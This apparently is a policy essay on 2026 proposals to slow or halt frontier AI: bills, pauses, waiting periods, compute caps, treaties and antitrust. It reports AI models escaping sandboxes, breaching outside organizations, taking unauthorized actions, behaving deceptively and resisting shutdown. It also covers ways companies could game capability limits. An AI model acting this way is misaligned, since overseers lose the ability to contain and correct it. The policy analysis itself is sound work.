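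Critics have focused on the precursor traits, any one of which would bring a system under the ban. These traits include helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and being able to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that the sponsors described current models as able to automate research and hack into computers. By the sponsors' own account, then, companies would be breaking the law as soon as it took effect.

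Reason is a libertarian magazine with little sympathy for the bill, but its criticism is good. Casar said the bill wouldn't pause all AI systems, but it's unclear which frontier models would remain legal. A court might read "automate" narrowly, since Anthropic estimated in September that AI did none of its research fully autonomously. But it would take a lawsuit to settle the word's meaning, and the bill punishes reckless violations as well as deliberate ones. Prosecutors would have wide discretion over whom to charge, much as officials already do over which models to clear.

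Representative Ro Khanna's planned Human Control Over AI Act has a narrower target. It would ban models that recursively improve themselves, or that change their own goals or shutdown controls, until federal safeguards exist and an agency approves the activity. *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026) also describes licences for training and deployment, and independent auditors inside every frontier company who would report directly to the agency. Anthropic's arrangement with METR lacks that reporting line. Khanna consulted METR and other safety nonprofits on the bill.

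A ban that lasts until the government finishes its rules gives companies a reason to help finish them, because delay costs them money. Under most other proposals, companies can carry on while Congress argues. The Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act would ban building or upgrading AI data centers until Congress passes laws requiring, among other things, government approval of AI products before release (Steptoe, *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker*, 2026). The danger is that a hostile administration could prolong the ban by never completing the safeguards.

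A separate proposal, a five-year moratorium on AI that builds AI, would end on a set date instead. Pulse Augur's *Lawmakers eye regulation for AI-building-AI systems* summarizes the column by Forbes contributor Lance Eliot that brought the proposal to public attention. A fixed end date is easy to understand and prevents officials from quietly extending the ban. But five years may be far too long if researchers solve the main problems early, or too short if they don't. The hardest part is defining "AI that builds AI", because AI already writes code and runs experiments for its developers, and a ban on all of that would be very different from a ban on fully autonomous research.

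Anthropic's draft bill would make intervention much harder. Politico published it in October 2026, after the company had circulated it confidentially in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Requiring a court's approval would protect a company from having its model blocked by an unexplained letter on a Friday evening. Requiring the risk to be imminent is more questionable. A model that is likely to help cause a disaster in a year may not qualify, and by then thousands of customers may depend on it.

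Anthropic's draft would not require evaluators to be licensed, whereas *The Frontier Act* (2026), a House bill, would use licensed outside assessors to review very large developers. Safety advocates considered Anthropic's draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. The draft would also override some state laws. Anthropic conceded that the wording on this point was not precise enough and promised to rewrite it.

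### Three years without state laws on AI development

Congress can also remove decision points. On June 4, 2026, Republican Representative Jay Obernolte and Democratic Representative Lori Trahan released a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would create a federal standard and bar states for three years from enacting or enforcing laws that specifically regulate how companies develop AI models. AI Central's *Free to Build* (2026) describes this approach as regulating how AI is used while letting developers decide how to build it.

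That distinction matters because most of the triggers discussed here are about building AI systems. A state might still be able to decide whether its hospitals may depend on a frontrunner's system, but it could not require the frontrunner to stop and get approval when a training run passed a certain size or a model began building its successor. The draft could also suspend parts of the reporting laws in California, New York and Illinois, which would also leave state legislators with less information.

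If the draft became law in mid-2027, the block would last until mid-2030. At the recent rate measured by METR, the length of tasks AI can finish would grow about 500-fold by then. State legislatures would hold well over a hundred regular sessions during the block but could not respond with a law on AI development.

The block has a democratic argument in its favor. A California law on training affects people everywhere who use or depend on the resulting model, and most of them can't vote in California. One national rule would also spare developers from meeting many different thresholds. The argument is much stronger if Congress creates an effective federal trigger before it removes the state ones, and Congress's record gives little reason to expect that. In August 2026, Steptoe listed only one enacted federal AI law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which deals with sexual images published without consent.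 The Office of Sen. Mike Moore said in *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy* that Massachusetts had passed a similar law almost a year earlier.

The three-year block has been the most controversial part of the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. One critic quoted there warned that without enough federal workers, the bill would be "just words on paper." The bill was only a discussion draft, meant to gather comments before formal introduction (Mitchell, 2026, *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*).

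### How long Europe's rules have lasted

The European Union has so far been the most successful at keeping a compute trigger in law. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 without one. Negotiators added the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold in December 2023, a year after ChatGPT's release had shown how quickly general-purpose models were advancing, and the act entered into force in August 2024. The Commission's powers to enforce the rules for general-purpose models took effect on schedule in August 2026.

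An amendment postponed many of the act's duties for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. It took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before those duties were due to start, and also moved the duties for AI built into regulated products to August 2, 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Commission had proposed the amendment about eight months earlier, in November 2025. The original duties had taken more than three years to enact.

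Part of the explanation is that companies were waiting for technical standards that European standards bodies hadn't finished, so the duties were hard to meet on time. The compute threshold needed no such standards because the number was already in the law. It also affected far fewer companies, which may have mattered just as much. Still, legislators who want a trigger to last would do well to leave as little as possible to be decided later. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act leaves a lot to be decided, since its pause ends only after the government creates a department and that department writes its rules.

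### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Voluntary triggers are quicker to create but easier to abandon. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause the training of more capable models if its safety measures fell behind. The company chose the thresholds, judged whether its models had crossed them, and could rewrite the policy, which it did in February 2026, removing its unilateral commitments to pause.

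In the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic said that its thresholds had been hard to apply because tests often couldn't show clearly whether a model had crossed one. It also said that the political climate had turned against regulation and that the company couldn't build the strongest safeguards without cooperation from governments and other developers. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, argued in the press that stopping wouldn't help anyone if competitors kept going.

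Kaplan's argument is reasonable, and also convenient for a company that would lose customers by stopping. It applies to nearly any promise by a single company, because the pressure to break the promise is greatest when the threshold is close and rivals are catching up. A law would relieve some of that pressure by binding American competitors too, though not Chinese ones. It wouldn't fix the unclear tests that left even METR unsure whether Anthropic's models had crossed the early warning threshold by July.

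In September, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, quoted Anthropic's 2023 pledge. According to MeriTalk, the office argued that none of the companies that had talked about pausing had taken meaningful steps to follow through.

### The Hugging Face breach as an unplanned trigger

An incident sometimes prompts action that no law requires. OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face breach in July 2026 gave legislators a reason to introduce bills quickly. Lieu and Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23, within days of the disclosure (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act followed in August.

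Sanders and Casar announced their ban on September 3, about seven weeks after the breach, and published the text on September 23. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* notes that the announcement referred to the Hugging Face attack. Their argument for a ban was stronger by then, because Anthropic had disclosed three cases of its models getting unauthorized access to outside organizations and Meta had disclosed one. Also on September 3, two other representatives introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act, which Common Dreams describes as a plan for voluntary standards on using AI agents. Khanna announced his bill at the end of September. None of these measures has become law.

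Not all of these ideas came from the breach. The text of the Kill Switch bill is dated July 13, ten days before its introduction, and Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) places the breach in the week before the introduction. Lieu could move fast because he already had a draft. The monitoring bill also responded to a July statement, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the government to support tools for pacing automated AI development.

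Because the bill was written before the disclosure, its definition of an incident has a gap. It excludes events during "red-teaming or other structured testing," and the breach began in a test. The government could argue that the exclusion ended when the models left the controlled environment and attacked another company, while OpenAI could argue that the models were still working on the test they had been given. Congress has good reason to protect developers who discover bad behavior in a laboratory, but it could specify that the protection ends when a model reaches someone else's computers.

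Incidents also direct attention to sudden, visible failures, but many AI security choices become hard to reverse without one. If hospitals gradually come to depend on the frontrunner, there may never be a day when a shutdown order makes sense. Congress could write a trigger for gradual change based on the share of hospitals and power companies that depend on a single developer. If an independent agency certified that the share had passed, say, 40 percent, the law could pause new long-term contracts for 90 days while Congress voted on whether to keep the arrangement or pay for alternatives. Congress has used guaranteed votes with deadlines for trade agreements. None of the main bills would force a vote on whether protection should rest with a few actors or many, and the Kill Switch and superintelligence bills would each give more power to one federal department.

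### Prospects in the next Congress

Sponsors will have to reintroduce their bills in January 2027, when Democrats take control of both houses. Before the election, Cappelletti (2026) wrote in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the ban faced "long odds" under the Republican majority. Its chances of a hearing are now much better. Representative Yassamin Ansari wants Democrats to put a pause and a ban at the top of their agenda on the first day, but Wilkins is unsure whether more moderate Democrats will agree.

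President Trump is a larger obstacle. In September he told the United Nations that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, and he describes AI development as a race the United States must win. Overriding his veto would take a two-thirds vote in both houses. Sponsors could attach a narrow measure to a defense or spending bill that he wants to sign, but that would be much harder with a bill that creates a cabinet department and threatens companies with dissolution.

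The Kill Switch Act probably has a better chance of passing than the ban. It has a Republican cosponsor and the support of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that declined to endorse the ban and called for a more measured approach. Casar himself now talks about a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement that some Republicans might support. For a definition of recursive self-improvement, he pointed to the superintelligence bill, which according to Reason uses the term once without defining it.

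Even after Congress passed either bill, the rules or recommendations it calls for could take months. If Congress enacted the Kill Switch Act on July 1, 2027, the secretary would have until the end of September to write the rules that require companies to maintain a shutdown capability. If it enacted the Risk Evaluation Act on the same day, the recommendations for permanent oversight would be due in late June 2028, and Congress would then have to turn them into law. Mid-2028 is also the latest date that the AI Futures Project's methods give for a superhuman AI researcher. If those forecasts are even roughly right, Congress would still be considering the recommendations when companies made the choices that the testing program was supposed to inform.

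## Pauses, waiting periods and compute caps

Congress would have more time to finish its work if AI companies slowed down. Some of the measures that could slow them would stop more than others.

| Measure | What stops | What continues |
|---|---|---|
| Full pause | All work on more capable models | Use of existing models, safety research |
| Delay to one training run | Pretraining of a company's next model | Experiments, later stages of training, work at other companies |
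| Waiting period | Use of a new model to improve its successors, for a fixed time | Research with older models |
| Compute cap | Research that needs more than a fixed amount of compute | Service to customers, research under the cap |
| Blocking | Training, use or release of a model without adequate safeguards | Work on every other model |

For years, support for such measures came mostly from academics, AI skeptics and opponents of data centers. In the summer of 2026, founders and chief scientists of the leading companies joined them.

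### "Pacing the Frontier" and Amodei's essays

On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier," a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for slowing automated AI development. A copy of the list made that day has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous (akrolsmir, *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). A week later there were more than 1,300, according to a statement in which Democratic congressman Josh Gottheimer supported the letter and called for mandatory rules (Josh Gottheimer's office, *STATEMENT*, 2026).

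The signatories include Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They didn't ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said they wanted the option of a slowdown, with a third party to support it when the time came. This fits the timing test, since a pause that nobody has prepared may start too late to help.

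The signatories wanted government help because they face a prisoner's dilemma. Each company might prefer that all of them slow down, but each gains most if it keeps going while its rivals stop. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the signatories acknowledged this, and that OpenAI helped shape the wording they signed. That wording is vague, which probably helped persuade so many rivals to sign. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that nobody knows what "pacing" means in practice. He expects governments to try it soon anyway, and to adopt a flawed version if nobody has worked out a better one.

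In his September essay, Amodei argues that a slowdown in 2023 would have gained little because the models of that period were too weak to deceive anyone or carry out attacks, so researchers could learn little about those dangers from them. Current models can do both, and he thinks an extra year or two of research on them, before AI reaches critical capabilities, could greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps: embedded evaluators, coordination among companies in democracies, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft agreed within hours, according to the commentator Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Jensen Huang of Nvidia disagreed, and officials in Washington called it a hoax.

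The November essay turns the plan into an outline for a law that would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. They would have to assess risks each time they started training a new frontier model or using it internally. They would then have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to help improve later ones, and a qualified agency could make the wait much longer. The government could also block a model's training, internal use or release through a defined administrative process. The Senate's Risk Evaluation Act does not cover internal use.

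Hours later, Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reported that developers would have to show adequate safeguards before each increase in capability. OpenAI's proposal is much less detailed than Amodei's. 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026), citing TechCrunch, noted that OpenAI's proposal gives government no role.

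### What the companies have done

By then both companies had already stopped work more than once. In August, OpenAI paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox (a closed test environment), according to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026). Two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed a several-week pause in training unreleased models. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) traces that pause to two incidents reported in late July, including one in which Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions.

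Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that they could return only after their teams met exit criteria. Exit criteria set in advance the condition for ending a halt, as a trigger does for starting one. Anthropic both wrote these criteria and judged whether its teams had met them.

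OpenAI paused again in September, stopping training and evaluation of its most capable model. According to 凤凰网, in one earlier incident an agent doing a search task in training found a gap in OpenAI's internet restrictions and used a public chatbot service, which exposed users' images. Other incidents involved unauthorized access to government websites.

Late that month Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model due for release in October. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said it fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorized tasks. This is the clearest example so far of blocking a model over its safety, though OpenAI was judging its own model. OpenAI released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November, so customers waited only a few weeks longer for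 a new flagship.

In its latest delay, Anthropic moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment. No incident prompted the delay. When a model advances the frontier, Anthropic is also trying a 14-day wait before using it for research on making future models more capable, though it can use the model for safety and security work immediately. It has paused general releases of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve, and is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security. According to Parekh, Amodei calls these steps experiments, not permanent commitments.

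Some readers suspected that the delay was for show. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether Anthropic might have just finished a round of pretraining and planned to spend those weeks on later stages anyway. Another replied that someone inside would expose a fake pause. METR's embedded staff could check more directly by asking which run the company had scheduled for November and how it had used the reserved chips instead. Investors seemed untroubled, as Anthropic's shares, on the market for less than two weeks, rose about 8 percent in early trading that day. That suggests they either admired the caution or didn't expect it to cost much.

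### How much time these measures gain

The AI Futures Project estimated how Anthropic's steps would affect when very capable AI arrives. Lifland reports that the six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, although he thinks this estimate is slightly low. The effect is small because research continues during the delay. The run that starts in January can use methods improved over those six weeks, so the finished model may be better than one started in November.

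A waiting period gains more time. If Anthropic's 14-day version applied throughout the period of rapid progress, it would delay full automation of AI research by about 2 weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 4 weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay them by about 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months, respectively.

These are medians from wide distributions, and Lifland says the uncertainty is high. The figures for the longer wait also assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement to a model. He calls this generous, since Amodei's version covers only models with significantly greater capabilities. A developer could avoid Amodei's rule by making many improvements, each too small to count.

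An example with invented numbers shows why the later milestone moves further. Each new model requires eight months of work at today's speed, and each one doubles the speed of research once it can help. With a three-month waiting period, researchers do the first three months of work on model 2 at the old speed, then finish the remaining five months of work in 2.5 months at double speed.

| Model | Finished without a wait (month) | Finished with a three-month wait (month) | Delay (months) |
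|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| 2 | 12 | 13.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 14 | 17 | 3 |
| 4 | 15 | 19 | 4 |

Each generation adds to the delay because the wait starts again. Model 3 never helps build model 4, because the developer finishes model 4 before model 3's three-month wait ends. A waiting period therefore works best when AI is speeding up its own development, which is also when a slow legislature most needs the time.

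Still, the gains are modest. The legislature in the hospital example was nine months late, and even five more months would leave it four months late. Lifland supports the waiting period but wants a longer one.

### Counting chips or judging models

Amodei also wants to stop companies from training or deploying models that reach certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match. A company would presumably have to make a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. Lifland thinks risk assessment is too immature a science to avoid disputed judgment calls. He would still give the government the power to block models, because the alternative is to let companies weigh the risks of their own products.

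His group would rather cap the compute used for AI research. Researchers need chips to run experiments, train trial models and, increasingly, operate the AI systems that do the research. Suppose a company has a million chips and uses 600,000 of them for research. If a law limited research to 100,000 chips, the company could still have any number of automated researchers, but they would have to share a sixth as many chips as before. Progress would probably slow by less than five-sixths, because the company would drop its least promising experiments first. It could use the other 900,000 chips to serve customers.

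An inspector could enforce a compute cap by counting chips, without having to prove that a particular model was dangerous. A cap also slows the discovery of better algorithms, which a limit on finished models allows to continue. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) uses the term "overhang" for progress that companies have found but not yet used. Someone could leak or steal it, or a company could use it all at once when the limit ended. Caps create an overhang too, since a company could move its chips back to research.

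Leicht similarly worries that a full pause could end with AI development resuming in a worse position. Larsen and colleagues reply that an overhang does more harm than good only if the later burst of progress takes away more time than the slowdown gained. Governments could also lift the limits gradually.

The main practical difficulty with a cap is distinguishing research from other uses of compute. The same chips can answer a customer's question or generate answers that train the next model, so an inspector needs to know what the chips are doing as well as how many there are. Evaluators embedded in the company could help if the company couldn't dismiss them.

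Pachocki has suggested another measurable limit, based on perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text. Developers would agree not to cross a given level until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specific milestone. Larsen and colleagues point out that companies could game this limit. Perplexity becomes infinite if a model gives zero probability to something in the test text, so a very capable model that could never produce the letter Z would get the worst possible score on any text containing one. Auditors would easily catch that trick, but there are probably subtler ones.

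Companies could also shift effort to later stages of training. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with o3, a later OpenAI model trained to reason. Their pretraining loss was about the same, but GPT-4o scored 127 on an index of capabilities and o3 scored 149. Lorica adds that Anthropic fears a limit on pretraining would push companies toward reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. Larsen and colleagues think today's pretrained models might already be good enough to become superhuman researchers through later training alone.

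They support the limit anyway, as a starting point that others could amend, as long as a reasonable third party judges compliance. Pachocki's proposal doesn't name one. Kaplan likewise treats loss as one possible part of a larger system.

### Three agreements between countries

These limits would bind only the companies that adopt them or the countries that pass them into law, so several groups have designed slowdowns for more than one country. The strictest is a draft agreement published in November 2025 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the threshold at which the European Union presumes systemic risk. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would require notice and monitoring.

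Anyone with a cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to keep it in a registered, monitored facility. The two limits support each other, because 16 H100s, each performing about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training, would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations. The draft also bans research that would make small training runs more powerful or cheating harder to detect. Inspectors would track chips from the factory onward, and governments would contribute intelligence and whistleblower reports. If a country kept building anyway, the coalition could respond with sanctions, then sabotage, and finally military force.

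Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten proposed the Conditional AI Safety Treaty in 2025, building on an idea from the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit in the Netherlands. Developers above a compute threshold would undergo audits of their models, information security and governance, but would not automatically have to pause. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable.

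Plan A, set out in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (ai-2040.com), would slow AI development without stopping it. The group presents this detailed scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, a deal between the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The deal prohibits a rapid intelligence explosion, a burst of progress driven by automated AI research. Training data centers publish their methods and model designs, while data centers that serve customers stay private. Companies in several countries reach similar levels of capability, so no single project builds an overwhelming lead. If the deal collapses, the two sides destroy the compute built under it, for example with kill switches that each holds over the other's chips.

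| Design | What it limits | How others check | What happens to violators | Who decides when it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft | Training above 10²⁴ operations, large unmonitored clusters, some research | Chip tracking, inspections, intelligence | Sanctions, up to military force | The member governments, with technical advice |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | Models above a compute threshold that fail an audit | Audits by safety institutes | A pause, enforced by national governments | The network of institutes |
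| Plan A | Fast progress through automated AI research | Open research at training centers | Destruction of compute built since the deal | The US and Chinese governments |

### Who would end the halt

The rule for ending a halt matters at least as much as the rule for starting it, because that is when somebody decides what comes next. If the United States and China were the only members, either one could prolong a halt indefinitely under a rule that both must vote to lift it, while either could end it under a rule that it lapses unless both vote to renew it. The first rule suits people whose main fear is AI, and the second suits people whose main fear is a permanent authority over it. Under both rules, every other country is affected by a decision it has no vote in.

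MIRI's draft agreement has no fixed end date and is meant to last until AI development can continue without catastrophic risk. Critics expect such an agreement to break down eventually, and the race to then restart at great speed with the chips and knowledge that had built up. One suggested fix is to destroy a large share of existing chips at the start. Plan A's kill switches serve a similar purpose for new chips.

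Under the Conditional Treaty, technical experts would make the decision, which should make it harder for a government to resume development for political reasons. But their independence is doubtful. The White House has blocked British testing, and a network whose members need Washington's permission to see a model could hardly overrule Washington.

MIRI's draft and the Conditional Treaty both make the end of a halt depend on whether experts judge that developers can build more capable AI without losing control of it or helping someone cause a catastrophe. The experts could decide that they can before anyone had chosen between centralized and pluralistic security, and whichever company restarted fastest could then settle the matter. A halt meant to create a decision point must also last until a body with standing has made that choice. MacAskill's proposed one-month pause comes closer to this,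 because an international convention would meet during it. Plan A makes part of the choice beforehand by spreading capable AI among several companies and countries.

### Whether a pause is feasible

Amodei calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable." He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are too great to give up, and that careful companies can build it safely. He expects AI to cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. His own father died of an illness that became curable a few years later. If he is right about AI, each year of delay would lead to many preventable deaths.

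The safety claim is weaker. Mowshowitz (2026) objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts this claim more than he argues for it, and that the argument for Anthropic's whole strategy depends on it. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far more than the year or two Amodei hopes to gain.

That disagreement determines how much China matters. Amodei says that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If Chinese developers continued at full speed, a 12-month American pause would use up the entire lead, whereas a six-week delay would use an eighth to a quarter of it. The loss may be smaller, because Chinese companies learn partly by copying American models and would have less to copy. Amodei would also tighten export controls to lengthen the lead. These measures might allow a delay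 of months, but not the many years that Lifland thinks necessary.

Lifland would therefore pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. If China refused and kept racing, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing. This plan needs a deadline, because even the Montreal Protocol took longer to negotiate and bring into force than the American lead would last. American officials would have to recognize within months that talks were failing, and negotiators on both sides would have reasons to pretend that they weren't.

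A Chinese analysis, from Fudan University, also treats participation by both countries as essential. It describes Anthropic's idea of a pause as conditional on laboratories in several countries stopping together, with effective verification. It also interprets the idea as part of the company's strategy to position itself on safety, so foreign governments may not take such offers at face value.

A commenter on StanislavKrym's post illustrates Anthropic's position with hypothetical numbers. If the company expects an 80 percent chance of a good outcome when it leads but 60 percent when a rival does, stopping alone makes a good outcome less likely. But the company should still prefer a joint pause if that would raise the chance to, say, 90 percent. The case against stopping alone is therefore weak evidence about whether countries should agree to stop together.

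### Antitrust law

American companies face a legal obstacle to agreeing to slow down, even among themselves. On September 18, 2026, six days after Amodei's first essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, the suit alleges that public support for slowing down by the companies' leaders amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors.

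The Sherman Act prohibits competitors from agreeing to restrain trade, and an agreement to produce less is a classic violation. Companies may still make similar decisions independently, so Anthropic and OpenAI could each delay a model without breaking the law. A private understanding to delay together would be much riskier. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported that Altman had told his staff earlier that month that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary safety pause with its rivals.

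Companies that agreed to pause AI development because racing was dangerous might not be able to defend the agreement on safety grounds in an antitrust case. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered an engineers' association's rule that barred members from competitive bidding. The association argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings, but the Court ruled that it couldn't justify the restraint by arguing that competition itself was unsafe.

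Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said safety work did not need to wait for one. In November the US Chamber of Commerce published the views of antitrust experts, most of whom opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Their caution makes sense, because a pause could also let the leading companies protect their position and raise prices.

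Courts generally protect competitors from antitrust liability when they jointly ask the government for a law, so "Pacing the Frontier" carries much less antitrust risk than a private deal would. The Defense Production Act also lets the government approve voluntary agreements among companies and gives the participants a defense against antitrust claims. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used that power in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies. But a waiting period written into law would be simpler, because every company would have to obey it without needing to agree with the others. It would also leave the terms to elected officials instead of the companies that profit from them.

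### Whether enforcement centralizes power

A halt should concern anyone who worries about centralized security, because enforcing it requires an authority that knows where the chips are, what they are running and who may use them. Even Buterin's proposed emergency cut in the world's compute would require a similar authority.

Inspections could be fairly unintrusive at first. A few companies make almost all the advanced chips, and most of the chips sit in large data centers, so inspectors wouldn't need anything like Bostrom's neck tags. But enforcement would get harder as algorithms improve. If the compute needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, an ability that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take about 4 × 10²¹ in five years. To keep the same level of protection, the 16-chip limit would have to fall below one chip, and inspectors would have to watch individual machines.

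MIRI's draft avoids this by restricting research that improves algorithms. But then the authority controls what scientists may study and publish, as well as what companies may build. A halt lasting decades would probably require that power, though one lasting a few months wouldn't.

Doing nothing might centralize power even more. If one developer automated AI research well before its rivals, it could gain a lead that nobody could close. The design of a halt also affects who holds power afterward. A ban on new training runs would preserve the current ranking, while Plan A would let others catch up during the slowdown. But the American and Chinese governments would still control Plan A's kill switches, so any country that ran its defenses in American or Chinese data centers would depend on the deal between them holding.

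## Standing international forums

Countries that would be affected by an AI deal between the United States and China already discuss AI in several standing forums. Using one would save most of the time needed to set up a new body. But if the forum can't make binding decisions, or meets only once a year, the companies and the two governments may still make the decisions without it.

### The UN's Panel and Dialogue

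The United Nations has the broadest forums. Its members promised two new bodies in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, and the General Assembly created them in August 2025 with resolution 79/325. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reviews research on AI's benefits and risks. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting of governments, companies, researchers and civil society "to discuss international cooperation, share best practices and lessons learned," according to Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*. Climate policy also separates scientific assessment from negotiation between governments, but climate negotiators, unlike participants in the Dialogue, can adopt treaties.

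The resolution limits both bodies to non-military matters. This limit suits AI security poorly, because armies and hospitals can both use a model that finds software flaws.

The Panel's 40 members serve three-year terms and speak for themselves, not for their governments. The UN secretary-general proposes them after an open call, and the General Assembly appoints them. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation. *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause ‘Catastrophic Harm’* (Shein, 2026) reports that more than 2,600 people from 140 countries were candidates for the first Panel. When the Assembly voted on the list in February 2026, 117 countries supported it and only two opposed it, Paraguay and the United States, which has the leading AI companies.

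The Panel's reports must be relevant to policy without prescribing it, so the Panel may warn that safeguards are failing but can't tell a government to stop a training run.

When the United Nations (2026) released the Panel's preliminary report on July 1, it highlighted the finding that safeguards can't keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities. Rudaw, a Kurdish news network, reported the Panel's findings that there is no scientific guarantee that AI will stay under human control and that some systems had resisted people's attempts to shut them down. According to Shein, the Panel also found that nobody can currently guarantee that AI won't cause catastrophic harm.

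These findings describe a missing proof and don't estimate the likelihood of disaster. They are also compatible with either side of the debate over who should hold powerful AI systems. Someone who fears losing control of AI might want only a few closely watched developers, or might worry that everyone would then depend on the same flawed system. Still, the Panel's geographic breadth gives its warnings some weight. Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026) notes that the members come from all five UN regional groups, so it is hard for Washington or Beijing to dismiss the report as the other's propaganda.

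The report aged quickly. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face later the same month, and the Panel's first comprehensive report isn't due until 2027.

### What the Geneva meeting agreed

The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on July 6 and 7, 2026. More than 3,000 people attended, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The program, published in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, set aside one hour for the Panel's report.

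The co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, recorded four "areas of emerging convergence," which UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces:

- AI can do a lot for development, provided that countries weigh its risks and build their own capacity instead of only gaining access;
- gaps in computing power, data and skills determine which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI;
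- governments must respect human rights, and protect children in particular, at every stage of AI's development and use;
- no single government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

The wording is the co-chairs' own account of the discussion. No government took on an obligation by attending, and none of the four points concerns a particular model, company or threshold.

| Step | Date | Time since the resolution |
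|---|---|---|
| General Assembly adopts resolution 79/325 | August 2025 | – |
| General Assembly appoints the Panel | February 2026 | 6 months |
| Panel releases its preliminary report | July 1, 2026 | 10 months |
| First Dialogue | July 6–7, 2026 | 10 months |
| Co-chairs' summary is public | By early September 2026 | About 12 months |
| Second Dialogue, in New York | May 2027 | 21 months |

The UN took about a year to go from a resolution to a non-binding summary, and governments had promised to create the Dialogue almost a year before the resolution. Later rounds should be quicker because the bodies now exist. But the second meeting comes ten months after the first, and at the recent growth rate METR measured, the length of tasks AI can finish would grow nearly sixfold in that time.

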